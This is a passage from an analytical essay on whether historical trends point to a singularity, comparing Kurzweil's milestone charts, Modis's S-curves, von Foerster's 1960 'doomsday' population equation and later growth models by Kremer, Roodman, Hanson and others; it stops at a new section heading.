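Korotayev accuses Kurzweil of mistaking a hyperbola for an exponential. Kurzweil had already given a kind of answer in a 2005 email to Kevin Drum, which Washington Monthly printed, about the chart that Drum had extended. He argued that a chart with two logarithmic axes can show past acceleration, but that "it is not valid to extend the line", because a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future. He said a valid projection needs a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical one. He added that exponential trends never reach a mathematical singularity, although they eventually reach "fantastic levels".

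Kurzweil was right that the line cannbe extended into the future, because on an axis marked 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago, the present is infinitely far along. But Drum had extended it only to the previous month, so the result could be compared with what had happened. Either the pattern had stopped at some point in the preceding 30 years or it had depended on where the chart ended, and Kurzweil did not say which in his reply.

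The reply also suggests a test. If the acceleration is exponential, the milestone rates should form a straight line on a chart with an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic vertical one. Kurzweil told Drum that he had drawn such a chart for the time that communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use, but that is a different and much shorter record. When Korotayev charted the milestones this way, the points bent sharply upwards, which is why the exponential curve accounted for so little of the variation. Korotayev is right that the milestone rates do not follow an exponential. Kurzweil's point about exponentials is also correct, but it means that his "Countdown to Singularity" chart has no end date.

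Kevin Kelly's objection, that such a chart puts the singularity at "now" whenever someone draws it, combines two arguments. One concerns exponential growth on ordinary axes. The curve seems to turn vertical near the right-hand edge of the chart, but extending the chart by ten years makes that section look flat and a new steep section appear further on. The Technium reproduces drawings by Philip Winston that show this happening several times. The argument is correct for exponentials, which look the same from every point along them, but not for a true hyperbola, whose endpoint stays at the same date however far the chart extends.

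Kelly's other argument is that events evenly spaced on a logarithmic time axis converge on the date of the chart. In his example, Benjamin Franklin would have found the singularity in 1800 if he had drawn the chart that year. That depends on whose events Franklin used. Modis's list, cut off at 1800, does not converge on that year, since the gap after the Renaissance alone points to 2106. To get 1800, Franklin would have had to add recent events of his own choosing.

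The *Cute Gimmick* post tries this for 1906, with printing 450 years earlier, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. It concludes that humans were due to transcend biology around 1945. The halving rule puts the endpoint even closer to the date of the list, since the last two gaps, of 40 and 18 years, imply 1916 and 1912. A blogger made up this list in 2006 to prove a point, so it is an illustration, not a historical test. The post ends by criticizing Kurzweil's real chart for combining the telephone, electricity and radio into one event, although each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. Plotted as three events about 15 years apart, they would have spoiled the straight line. Modis's list has a similar cluster at 1900, and splitting it the same way would raise the milestone rate there to one every 15 years, about four times the rate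 Korotayev's equation gives.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis, who compiled the list, rejects the singularity altogether. In his view, nothing grows exponentially for ever, and what looks like an exponential is the early part of a logistic curve. Logistic growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. If p is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, the exponential exceeds the logistic by p/(1 − p), which is 11 per cent when p is a tenth and 100 per cent at the midpoint.

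Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off. As Fisher and Severini describe his position, each S-curve gives way to a steeper one, and this "cascade of S-curves" keeps growing exponentially. Modis answers that the envelope of a cascade is also an S-curve. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves.

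To apply this to the milestones, Modis assumed that all were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then proportional to one divided by the gap, so he and Korotayev were studying the same quantity. Korotayev plotted it against calendar time, and Modis plotted it against the milestone's number in the list, from 1 to 28. On that axis, steadily shrinking gaps give an exponential curve with no end date, but adding up the gaps still gives one. Modis's exponential fit put the next milestone in 2009 and an infinite amount of change in about 2022 or 2023, though he thought this date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years.

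His logistic fit has no endpoint. Change per milestone follows a bell-shaped curve that peaked in the 1990s, and the next milestones fall at growing intervals, in 2033, 2078 and 2146. By this fit, people born in the 1940s would be the only people in the history of the universe to see three milestones in an 80-year life.

The milestones give little reason to prefer the logistic curve to an exponential. Twenty years after his original study, Modis wrote that the two fits describe the data about equally well, except for the most recent point, which the exponential overestimates. That point is the 45-year gap between the cluster at 1950 and the one at 1995. A steady halving would have made it about 25 years, so a single extra milestone in the mid-1970s, perhaps the personal computer, would have removed most of the difference. In 2012, Modis had called the evidence from the fit "weak" and relied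 more on the absence of new milestones since the 1990s. Because the logistic curve is symmetric, putting the midpoint of all change in the 1990s also implies that the universe should end in roughly another 15 billion years, an odd conclusion that Modis accepts.

Logistic forecasts have a mixed record even for quantities that people can count. Modis fitted an S-curve to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, when many forecasters were predicting catastrophe. The curve had a ceiling of 2.3 per cent of all deaths. The rise ended at about that level around 1995, and deaths then fell as medication improved. His forecast for the internet failed. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), Modis put use at 68 per cent of the US population and declared the boom years over. In 2012 he wrote that the United States had already reached its ceiling of 72 per cent, and that use outside the US and the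 European Union would rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years.

By that time, 83 per cent of American adults were already online, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), and the share has since reached 97 per cent. The World Bank's *Internet users for the United States*, which covers all ages and so is closer to the population Modis was measuring, gives 90 per cent for 2020 and 95 per cent for 2024. Worldwide, the share is 74 per cent, according to *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) from the UN telecommunications agency, ITU. The US and the EU hold about a tenth of the world's people, so the share elsewhere must be around 70 per cent or higher, more than twice the ceiling.

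Modis's internet forecast allowed for growth past its ceiling, because he expected a new S-curve to begin after a decade or so of slow growth, particularly in poorer countries. But if a new curve can start whenever growth passes the old ceiling, the ceiling rules out very little, and Modis ends up relying on much the same cascade of S-curves as Kurzweil. The internet forecast at least used annual counts of a well-defined quantity, while his forecast of a slowdown in history rests on 27 gaps between events he selected himself, especially the last gap.

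## The population equation and its date of 13 November 2026

World population is a fairer test of the convergence argument than any list of milestones, because counting people doesn't require judging which events were important, and new figures come out every year. In 1960 three researchers published an equation for world population with an endpoint of 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

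### The equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, started from an assumption about cooperation. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does among fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can communicate and join forces against nature, so the authors supposed that a larger human population might grow faster. They let the yearly growth rate rise with the population N:

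growth rate = a₀ N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. Multiplying the rate by N gives the yearly gain, and integrating that gives

N = K / τ^k

where τ is the number of years left before the endpoint and K is a third constant, which depends on the other two. If k is exactly 1, this is a simple hyperbola.

The authors searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, in almanacs, encyclopaedias and United Nations publications, among other places. They threw out figures that seemed to be copies of one another. The best fit to the rest was

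- endpoint: 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years
- K: 1.79 × 10¹¹, give or take 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k: 0.990, give or take 0.009

The equation typically missed the population estimates by about 7 per cent. This fit is better evidence of a hyperbola than a fit to milestone rates is, because population, unlike a milestone rate, is measured separately from the time left before the endpoint.

The decimal in 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. The estimate's margin of error was five and a half years, too wide to support an exact day.

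The authors also ran the equation backwards, for fun. It gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, which is conceivable, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They remarked that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back, so they never offered the equation as a law for all of history.

The equation is no more believable near its end date. The authors wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. With their constants, the equation gives about 62 trillion people one day before that date, each with some two square metres of land.

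### What Charlemagne could have predicted

If an endpoint always falls shortly after the forecaster's own time, it probably reflects the forecaster more than history. Schmidhuber's imaginary historian of 1525, for example, expected convergence around 1540. Von Foerster and his co-authors made a calculation that bears on this problem. They found that Charlemagne, given the equation and the population evidence he could have had, would have predicted the endpoint to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about 10 years.

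These errors are large, but they shrink as the endpoint approaches. Charlemagne's error is about a quarter of the roughly 1,200 years that remained until the endpoint in his time, and Napoleon's is about an eighth of the 220 that remained in his. More importantly, all three rulers would have placed the endpoint centuries after their own deaths, and no milestone list has passed a test like this.

The check is weaker than it looks because the paper does not show the calculation, and nobody in the ninth century had an estimate of the world's population. The evidence attributed to Charlemagne can only come from modern reconstructions of population in the centuries before him, and reconstructions made since the paper point to a very different date.

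### The equation against the record

The table compares the equation's population figures, calculated with the 1960 constants, with modern estimates. The last column gives the yearly growth rate the equation requires, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Growth rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
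| 1994 | 5.64 | 5.7 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2016 | 16.9 | 7.5 | 9.1% |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 | 26% |

The equation's total overtook the real population in about 1994. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds the population still ahead of the equation in that year, halfway to the endpoint. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993. The equation's total was about 11 per cent too high by 2000, more than twice the real population by 2016, and nearly six times the real population by 2023.

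The close match in 1994 is partly luck. Until then the equation's figures had been too low, by 7 or 8 per cent in 1960 and by about 11 per cent in both 1970 and 1980. These errors were larger than its typical error over the previous two thousand years, but they looked like confirmation because there were more people than predicted. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two follow-ups that *Science* published, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Umpleby's title was accurate, since the equation gives 4.7 billion for 1987, when the population passed 5 billion.

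The growth rate departed from the equation before the total did. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. The peak was a little over 2 per cent a year. From 1978 onwards the equation required more than 2 per cent, and more each year, while the real rate was falling. The total kept up for another decade and a half only because of its head start. Anyone who had plotted the growth rate in 1980 could have seen that the pattern had broken, although the population was still above the equation's figure.

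The arrival of the date therefore tested very little. The margin of error of five and a half years allows an endpoint as late as 2032. But even with that endpoint and the other constants unchanged, the equation gives 19.5 billion people for 2023, which is far too many.

The press marked the occasion anyway. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called the estimate "dead wrong", put the population at around 8.3 billion, and noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births. The BBC asked the mathematician Sarah Hart for her opinion the day before the endpoint. Her post about it, *News just in* (Hart, 2026), gives much the same reasoning as the paper, that people can think their way around limits that would stop bacteria. Shendruk listed the date alongside about 280 other dated predictions of the end of the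 world, going back to the Jewish revolt against Rome, and read them all as records of what people feared at the time. That reading fits the mood of 1960 well enough, though few of the other predictions probably came with an equation that was still roughly right thirty years later.

### When hyperbolic growth began and ended

Hyperbolic growth is easy to recognize on a plot of 1/N against time, where it appears as a straight line that falls to zero at the endpoint. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 this way and found that no single straight line fits the whole record.

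Until about 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential and very slow, and the population took about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then accelerated gently along a curve whose endpoint is 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The population follows the steep hyperbola only after that, and he calculates that curve's endpoint as 2030. He dates the end of hyperbolic growth to about 2000, when the data points begin to rise above the line.

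This undermines the story about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. On Yakovenko's figures, a forecaster with all the population data up to 1700 would have put the endpoint in 3130, an error of about 1,100 years. The date in the 2020s comes from the last three centuries of growth and could not have been calculated from earlier data. A change in energy supply that nobody in 1600 could have foreseen made the projected endpoint a millennium earlier. Population estimates for early periods are rough, so 3130 is not reliable either, but it is at least as good as the 24 estimates of 1960.

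The year 2000 is also too late a date for the end of hyperbolic growth. Without any correction for the slowdown, Yakovenko's constants give 3.5 billion people for 1960 and 8.5 billion for 2000, but the real totals were about 3.0 and 6.2 billion. The gap looks small on a graph of 1/N because 1/N is close to zero for all large populations.

To describe what happens instead of an infinite population, Yakovenko adds a cut-off to the hyperbola:

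N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the curve is almost the same as the old hyperbola. Close to 2030, it keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the population peaks and then declines as fast as it rose. The endpoint of 2030 depends on this cut-off. Yakovenko acknowledges that 2040 and 2050 also fit the data up to 2000 decently, but he rejects them because his cut-off would then fail to match the later figures.

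Unlike the original equation, this one makes a forecast that population data could refute within the next few years. It predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. If DeGeurin's figure of 8.3 billion is right, the population already seems to be above that peak, although Yakovenko used World Bank totals, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

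Other equations fit the same history. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) describe 12,000 years of population growth with a single equation from the physics of disordered materials. Exponential growth, logistic growth and von Foerster's hyperbolic formula are all special cases of it. If each can describe part of the same longer curve, a good hyperbolic fit over one period gives little reason to expect the hyperbola to continue.

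### Forecast, projection or joke

The simplest reading of the 1960 paper is as a failed forecast. Some of its wording supports this reading. The paper states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and it extends its conclusions about technology to the next three generations "with considerable confidence". Javier Birchenall took a similar view in *Science* in 2026, in a reflection titled "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) reports that Birchenall credited the paper with an innovative model and some successful predictions before its ultimate failure.

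One of the paper's successes was its prediction that technology would keep feeding a growing population, made when many people feared mass famine. TIME reported in 1960 that food production in advanced countries was already well ahead of population growth, and DeGeurin judges that von Foerster was right about this. The prediction about food was a genuine forecast, and it has held up much better than the date.

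The authors had a defence against the charge of failure. The paper's subtitle says that the population will approach infinity *if* it goes on growing as it had for two thousand years. In April 1962 they published a further reply in *Science* titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". If the equation was a projection, the slowdown did not refute it, because the condition was never met. The defence is sound, but a projection that events cannot refute also gains no support when events agree with it, so the good match of the early decades would not count in its favour. The defence is also inconsistent with saying "we can predict".

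Many readers doubted that the authors were serious. In March 1961 *Science* published eleven pages of letters by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), under the title *Doomsday*, with the authors' reply. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the demographer Ansley Coale wrote that most people in the field took the paper for a joke and that the theory could not survive scrutiny. The authors replied that human population growth is not simply a matter of births and deaths, as it might be for fruit flies, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist for help with the equations.

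Von Foerster's papers show that he worked on the effect. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in them that the authors originally had humanity "choke" to death, then changed this to being squeezed to death. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he never admitted in print that the paper was not entirely straightforward. When *Science* sent him a letter about the paper, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned that the letter was itself a joke and had to revise his reply in a hurry.

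The joke had a serious purpose. The last part of the paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. The authors calculated that doing this in 1960 would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to model people as if their behaviour never changed, and to persuade humanity to limit its population before the planet's limits did.

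Rocha goes further and says that the paper expected a people-stat to develop from social, biological or ecological limits, but that is hard to find in the text. The authors thought a control mechanism would be "extraordinarily difficult" to establish, and they made fun of optimists for hoping that "at some time, somehow, something will happen" to stop the growth. According to MacEachern's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. That is almost exactly the cut the authors had asked for, and it happened without a global control mechanism. Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, in which a larger population always grows faster and no term represents such a choice.

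### Whether anyone could have announced the break in advance

Korotayev takes the endpoint of his milestone curve as a sign that the acceleration is about to give way to a slowdown. On the same reading, von Foerster's equation was a success, because its endpoint fell in the 2020s and hyperbolic growth ended decades earlier.

This reading is too easy to confirm. No population can become infinite, so every hyperbolic population trend has to break before its endpoint. A break in 1965, 1994 or 2025 would have confirmed the reading equally well, whether it came from famine, plague or a gentle decline in births. To count as a forecast, the reading needs a date or a mechanism that could turn out to be wrong.

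Someone in 1960 could have used a little demography to predict the latest date by which population growth would fall below the equation's curve. Even where women have seven or eight children each and few people die young, a population grows by only about 4 per cent a year. The equation requires 4 per cent by 2002, so growth had to leave the curve by then, about 25 years before the endpoint, and it did. This would have been a respectable forecast, but it depends mostly on the limit on births. It also doesn't explain why growth began to slow in the 1960s, when it was only about 2 per cent a year.

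Yakovenko offers a more ambitious rule based on the growth time, which is how long the population would take to multiply by 2.7 at its current percentage growth rate. On a hyperbola, the growth time equals the time left before the endpoint. He argues that growth can't accelerate any further once the growth time falls to about the length of a human life, much as patterns in a turbulent fluid stop repeating at the smallest scales. In 1960 the endpoint was 67 years away, so the rule would have placed the break at almost exactly the right time.

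But Yakovenko published the rule in 2025, when the slowdown was already well known, and a lifetime is not a real barrier. At the growth rates of the late 1960s, the population would have multiplied by 2.7 in less than 50 years. His formula also puts the fastest percentage growth in 1998, at about 1.6 per cent, but the real peak was higher and came three decades earlier. The rule may be useful for a future hyperbola if its author first specifies how many years count as a lifetime and exactly what should happen then.

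One person did name a mechanism for slowing population growth in 1960. MacEachern found a letter to von Foerster, written that November by a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *Time*. She was pregnant again in middle age, with two teenage daughters, and described other women who had no real choice about having children. If women could have only the children they wanted, she wrote, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed with all she said. She gave no date, and access to birth control is only part of why families became smaller.

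## Whether a cause stands behind the curve

A curve fitted to past growth doesn't explain the growth, so we can't use it to tell when the growth will stop. A mechanism is more useful because it works only under certain conditions. If population grows faster and faster because better farming keeps more children alive, the pattern should hold while food limits the size of families and end when something else does. Researchers can then look for a break by checking what limits family size, as well as by watching the curve.

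Economists have worked out one such mechanism in detail, the feedback between people and technology that Korotayev proposed as the cause of his milestone curve. It is the best available explanation for the human part of the record.

### People, ideas and output

The standard version comes from the economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and it has two assumptions. The first goes back to Thomas Malthus. When people have more than they need to live on, more of their children survive, and the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level. Let N be the number of people and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land,

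output = A N^α

where α is less than 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A N^(α−1). If it always returns to the same level, N must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer puts 1 − α at about a third, so technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people.

The second assumption concerns ideas. Two farmers cannot use the same plough at once, but any number of farmers can use the same method of ploughing. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. So

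growth rate of A = gN

where g is the research productivity of one person. Since population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology,

growth rate of N = gN / (1 − α)

and multiplying both sides by N gives

dN/dt = [g / (1 − α)] N²

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) assumed a relation of this kind for population, whereas Kremer derived it from how people farm, have children and invent.

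Kremer tested the idea on population estimates for 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Growth averaged less than 0.00073 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600. Over the whole record, yearly growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. Applying that rate to the 1960 population of 3 billion gives an endpoint in 2023, so Kremer had in effect found von Foerster's curve again in a much longer record.

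However, the fit is poor for early history. With the same constant, the 4 million people of 10,000 BC would have needed about 48,000 years to reach the endpoint. In Kremer's data, the population grew to 170 million within 10,000 years, which requires a constant almost five times as large. Recent centuries largely determine the result because nearly all the growth happened then.

### Regions cut off after the Ice Age

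Kremer's second test compares separate regions, so it does not depend on a time series. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster and supported denser populations. The table gives Kremer's figures for about 1500, alongside the densities his equation produces when he sets its constant to match the Old World.

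| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither of these and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

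Those odds assume that nothing else about the regions would have produced the same ranking. But the Old World also had most of the wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would have put it first even if it had no more inventors than the other regions. The equation also fits the data poorly. It gives the Americas a sixth of their actual density, and to match the Old World, Kremer needed a constant about six times the one from his time series. With the time-series constant, the Old World would have had about 3 million people in 1500 instead of 407 million. Kremer acknowledges both mismatches and suggests that population estimates for 10,000 BC may be too low or his research equation too simple. The comparison is decent evidence that large, connected populations advance faster, but it lends little support to the exact square of N, which determines the curve's date.

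### Where the loop breaks

Kremer's fuller model also explains why population growth stopped accelerating. While technology improves slowly, births keep pace and income stays near subsistence. But even well-fed people can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, births fall behind and income per person starts to rise. Richer parents then have fewer children, partly because schooling costs more and partly because their time, especially women's time, has become more valuable. Technological progress, which had been speeding up population growth, therefore ends up slowing it.

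Kremer wrote 25 years after population growth had peaked, and he took the link between income and smaller families from existing studies, so he explained the break without having predicted it. But his explanation leads to predictions that the curve does not. For example, population growth should slow first where incomes rise first, whatever the date.

A change in one link is enough to turn hyperbolic growth into exponential growth. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer considered a more general equation for ideas:

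dA/dt = g N^ψ A^φ

Here ψ measures how much total research increases with population, and φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. The simple version has both equal to 1. If φ is less than 1, each further percentage gain in technology takes more effort than the last. Kremer found that ψ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5 could fit both ancient and modern history. As long as technology limits population, these values still make the growth rate of N proportional to N, and there is an endpoint. But if population grows at 1 per cent a year regardless of technology, then technology settles down to a growth rate of

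(6/5 × 1%) / (1 − 2/5) = 2% a year

which is exponential and has no endpoint. People discover ideas in exactly the same way in both cases. The only difference is that extra output no longer leads to extra people.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the same explanation to reconcile the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years with the constant growth rate of output per person in the leading economies over the last 150. If that explanation is right, extending the old acceleration into the future makes sense only if something new connects output to the production of ideas.

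### One acceleration or several jumps

Whether growth accelerated smoothly is also disputed. Most of this debate concerns world output, but economists estimate output for early history by multiplying guesses about population by a subsistence income, so those figures are not a separate record from the population estimates.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) makes the strongest statistical case for smooth acceleration. Roodman fitted world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 with an equation in which growth tends to rise with output, and random shocks, such as a plague or a run of inventions, alter everything afterwards. He then simulated 10,000 continuations from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

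These probabilities assume the equation is right, and Roodman says they leave out uncertainty about its form. The date also depends more on the recent past than on the long record. Simulations that start in 10,000 BC have a median endpoint of 1527, and the shocks matter so much that one simulated history exploded by 3000 BC while others had not by AD 5000.

Roodman also tested how likely each observation was under an equation fitted only to earlier data. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predicted range, which suggests that the nineteenth century was a break with the past. The last four observations, all since 1990, were low in that range. Six years later, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still had a median of 2047. Roodman now presents it as an outside view, a forecast based only on the historical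 record, to set against the reasonable expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less.

The economist Robin Hanson instead describes growth as a series of jumps. Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models world output as the sum of several exponential processes, each growing much faster than the one before and eventually outweighing it. Output doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 years under farming, and every 15 years under modern industry, with a less clearly defined mode in between. This sum differs from the data by 1.8 per cent on average, whereas the best hyperbola, with an endpoint in 2004, differs by 10 per cent. The comparison is biased towards the exponentials, because four of them need eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola needs at most three.

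Hanson did at least check his model against data he had held back. The sum of exponentials, fitted only to figures up to 1900, implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and actual output grew 37-fold. The version he prefers, which lets neighbouring modes blend, gave only 22-fold. It also has the industrial mode taking over in 2020, with output eventually doubling every 6.3 years. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, so growth has been moving away from that rate.

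Growth through a fixed number of exponential modes has no endpoint, but an unending series of jumps to faster modes might have one. Hanson reasoned that if the next jump resembles earlier ones, output could start doubling every couple of weeks within a century. (The abstract of another version of his paper puts the doubling time in days.) If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and is a hundred times faster than the last, the lengths of all future modes add up to a finite total, as halving intervals do. Hanson expects growth to reach physical limits first. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that the choice of model matters for forecasting, because growth by modes could continue at today's pace for a long time and then change abruptly.

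The ancient data may be too weak to decide the question. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Roodman quotes the compilers Kremer relied on, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, as saying that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Garfinkel also examined archaeological datasets and concluded that a single large change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. He adds that Kremer's model probably attributes too much early growth to innovation, and that newer data for one of its key constants may remove the hyperbolic growth altogether.

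Kremer had already argued that any bias in McEvedy and Jones's guesses should have made the result look less hyperbolic, because they believed that population rose after great inventions and then levelled off. This argument does not address error, and small errors can greatly change the growth rates. In Kremer's table, population grows from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, which is about 0.037 per cent a year in the first period and 0.061 per cent in the second. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50 per cent higher, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, and growth slows instead of accelerating. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended smooth acceleration in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, accepted that an error of this size was quite possible.

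Christiano mainly argued that three exponentials fit the relatively reliable data since 1500 very badly, and that a model with more adjustable constants should be preferred only if it fits much better. Roodman, replying under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, thought Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, Kremer's equation sets B to 1, but any B above zero produces an endpoint, and Roodman estimates B at about 0.55. He also allowed that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, possibly all of them in the past, and doubted that elaborate mathematics could do much with such bad data.

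Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the historical record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That is fair for the whole 12,000 years, but nearly all the reliable evidence of acceleration comes from the last five centuries. Over that period, a feedback loop would look much the same as a one-off industrial transition.

### Different causes for similar curves

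Even a well-established curve would not show what caused it. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, by the physicists Alessandro Bellina, Giordano De Marzo and Vittorio Loreto, derives both the milestone curve and the population curve from the idea that new things are combinations of old ones. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. It grows quickly because even a few elements can be combined in many ways. Ten elements form 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations of all sizes.

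For milestones, the physicists let combinations of every size count, with larger ones less likely to succeed. If M is the number of milestones so far,

dM/dt = ν e^(βM)

where ν sets the time scale and β depends on how often combinations succeed. Write ρ for the milestone rate, dM/dt. Each new milestone multiplies ρ by the same factor, so its percentage growth rate is βρ, and

dρ/dt = βρ²

The milestone rate therefore follows a hyperbola, as in Korotayev's fit. In the population model, growth depends only on pairs of people. N people form about N²/2 pairs, so dN/dt is proportional to N². The population itself then follows a hyperbola, whereas the number of milestones rises only logarithmically and its rate is hyperbolic. The physicists criticize earlier writers, including Korotayev, for treating the two patterns as products of one process.

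The physicists are right that the patterns differ, but neither of their explanations gives a convincing cause. For population, they count pairs because reproduction takes two people, but a city with twice as many people does not have four times as many couples raising children. Kremer gets the same N² from inventions and food supply, without using pairs, and a good fit cannot show which account is correct. For the milestones, the physicists say they know of no specific mechanism and so assume that any combination could matter, but it is hard to say what combining the extinction of the dinosaurs with the first flowering plants would mean.

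Their treatment of American patents is more persuasive. Patent offices file each invention under technology codes, so an invention really is a combination of listed elements. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes grew at a roughly constant pace until about 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time, with no endpoint. Combining elements therefore produces an endpoint only if the results also add to the stock of elements quickly enough.

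The physicists' refitted endpoints are 2058 for Modis's list, 2016 for Panov's, 2084 for world population and 2048 for world output. The physicists give little weight to any of these dates, because the equation has an endpoint only if time is continuous. If growth happens in steps, the equation gives a finite number at every step.

The quantity that starts at 1 and grows at first by 1 per cent a year becomes infinite after 100 years if it changes continuously. If it changes only once a year, by the amount the equation gives at the start of that year, it is about 30 in year 100. It remains finite after that, but reaches about 400 in year 105 and more than 20 million in year 108. Roodman makes the same point about economies, where the time innovations take to spread rules out infinite growth but not enormous growth.

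However, the result depends on what counts as a step. To forecast future milestones, the physicists moved from event to event instead of year to year, and got 2045 and 2065. Since 2065 is later than their endpoint of 2058, they concluded that the idea of a singularity does not apply. But their procedure makes each gap about two-thirds as long as the one before. The next milestones would fall in about 2077, 2086 and 2092, and the whole series converges around 2103, so counting in whole events moves the endpoint 45 years later but does not remove it.

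The random model in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) behaves similarly. Its goods come in whole numbers, yet it has a "time to infinity", and the paper gives the average and variance of that time. Finite steps remove the endpoint only if the time each step takes cannot become arbitrarily short. Real steps do have a minimum duration, because children take years to grow up and factories take time to build, but this limit comes from biology and engineering, and a fitted curve contains no information about it.

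### Research paid for out of output

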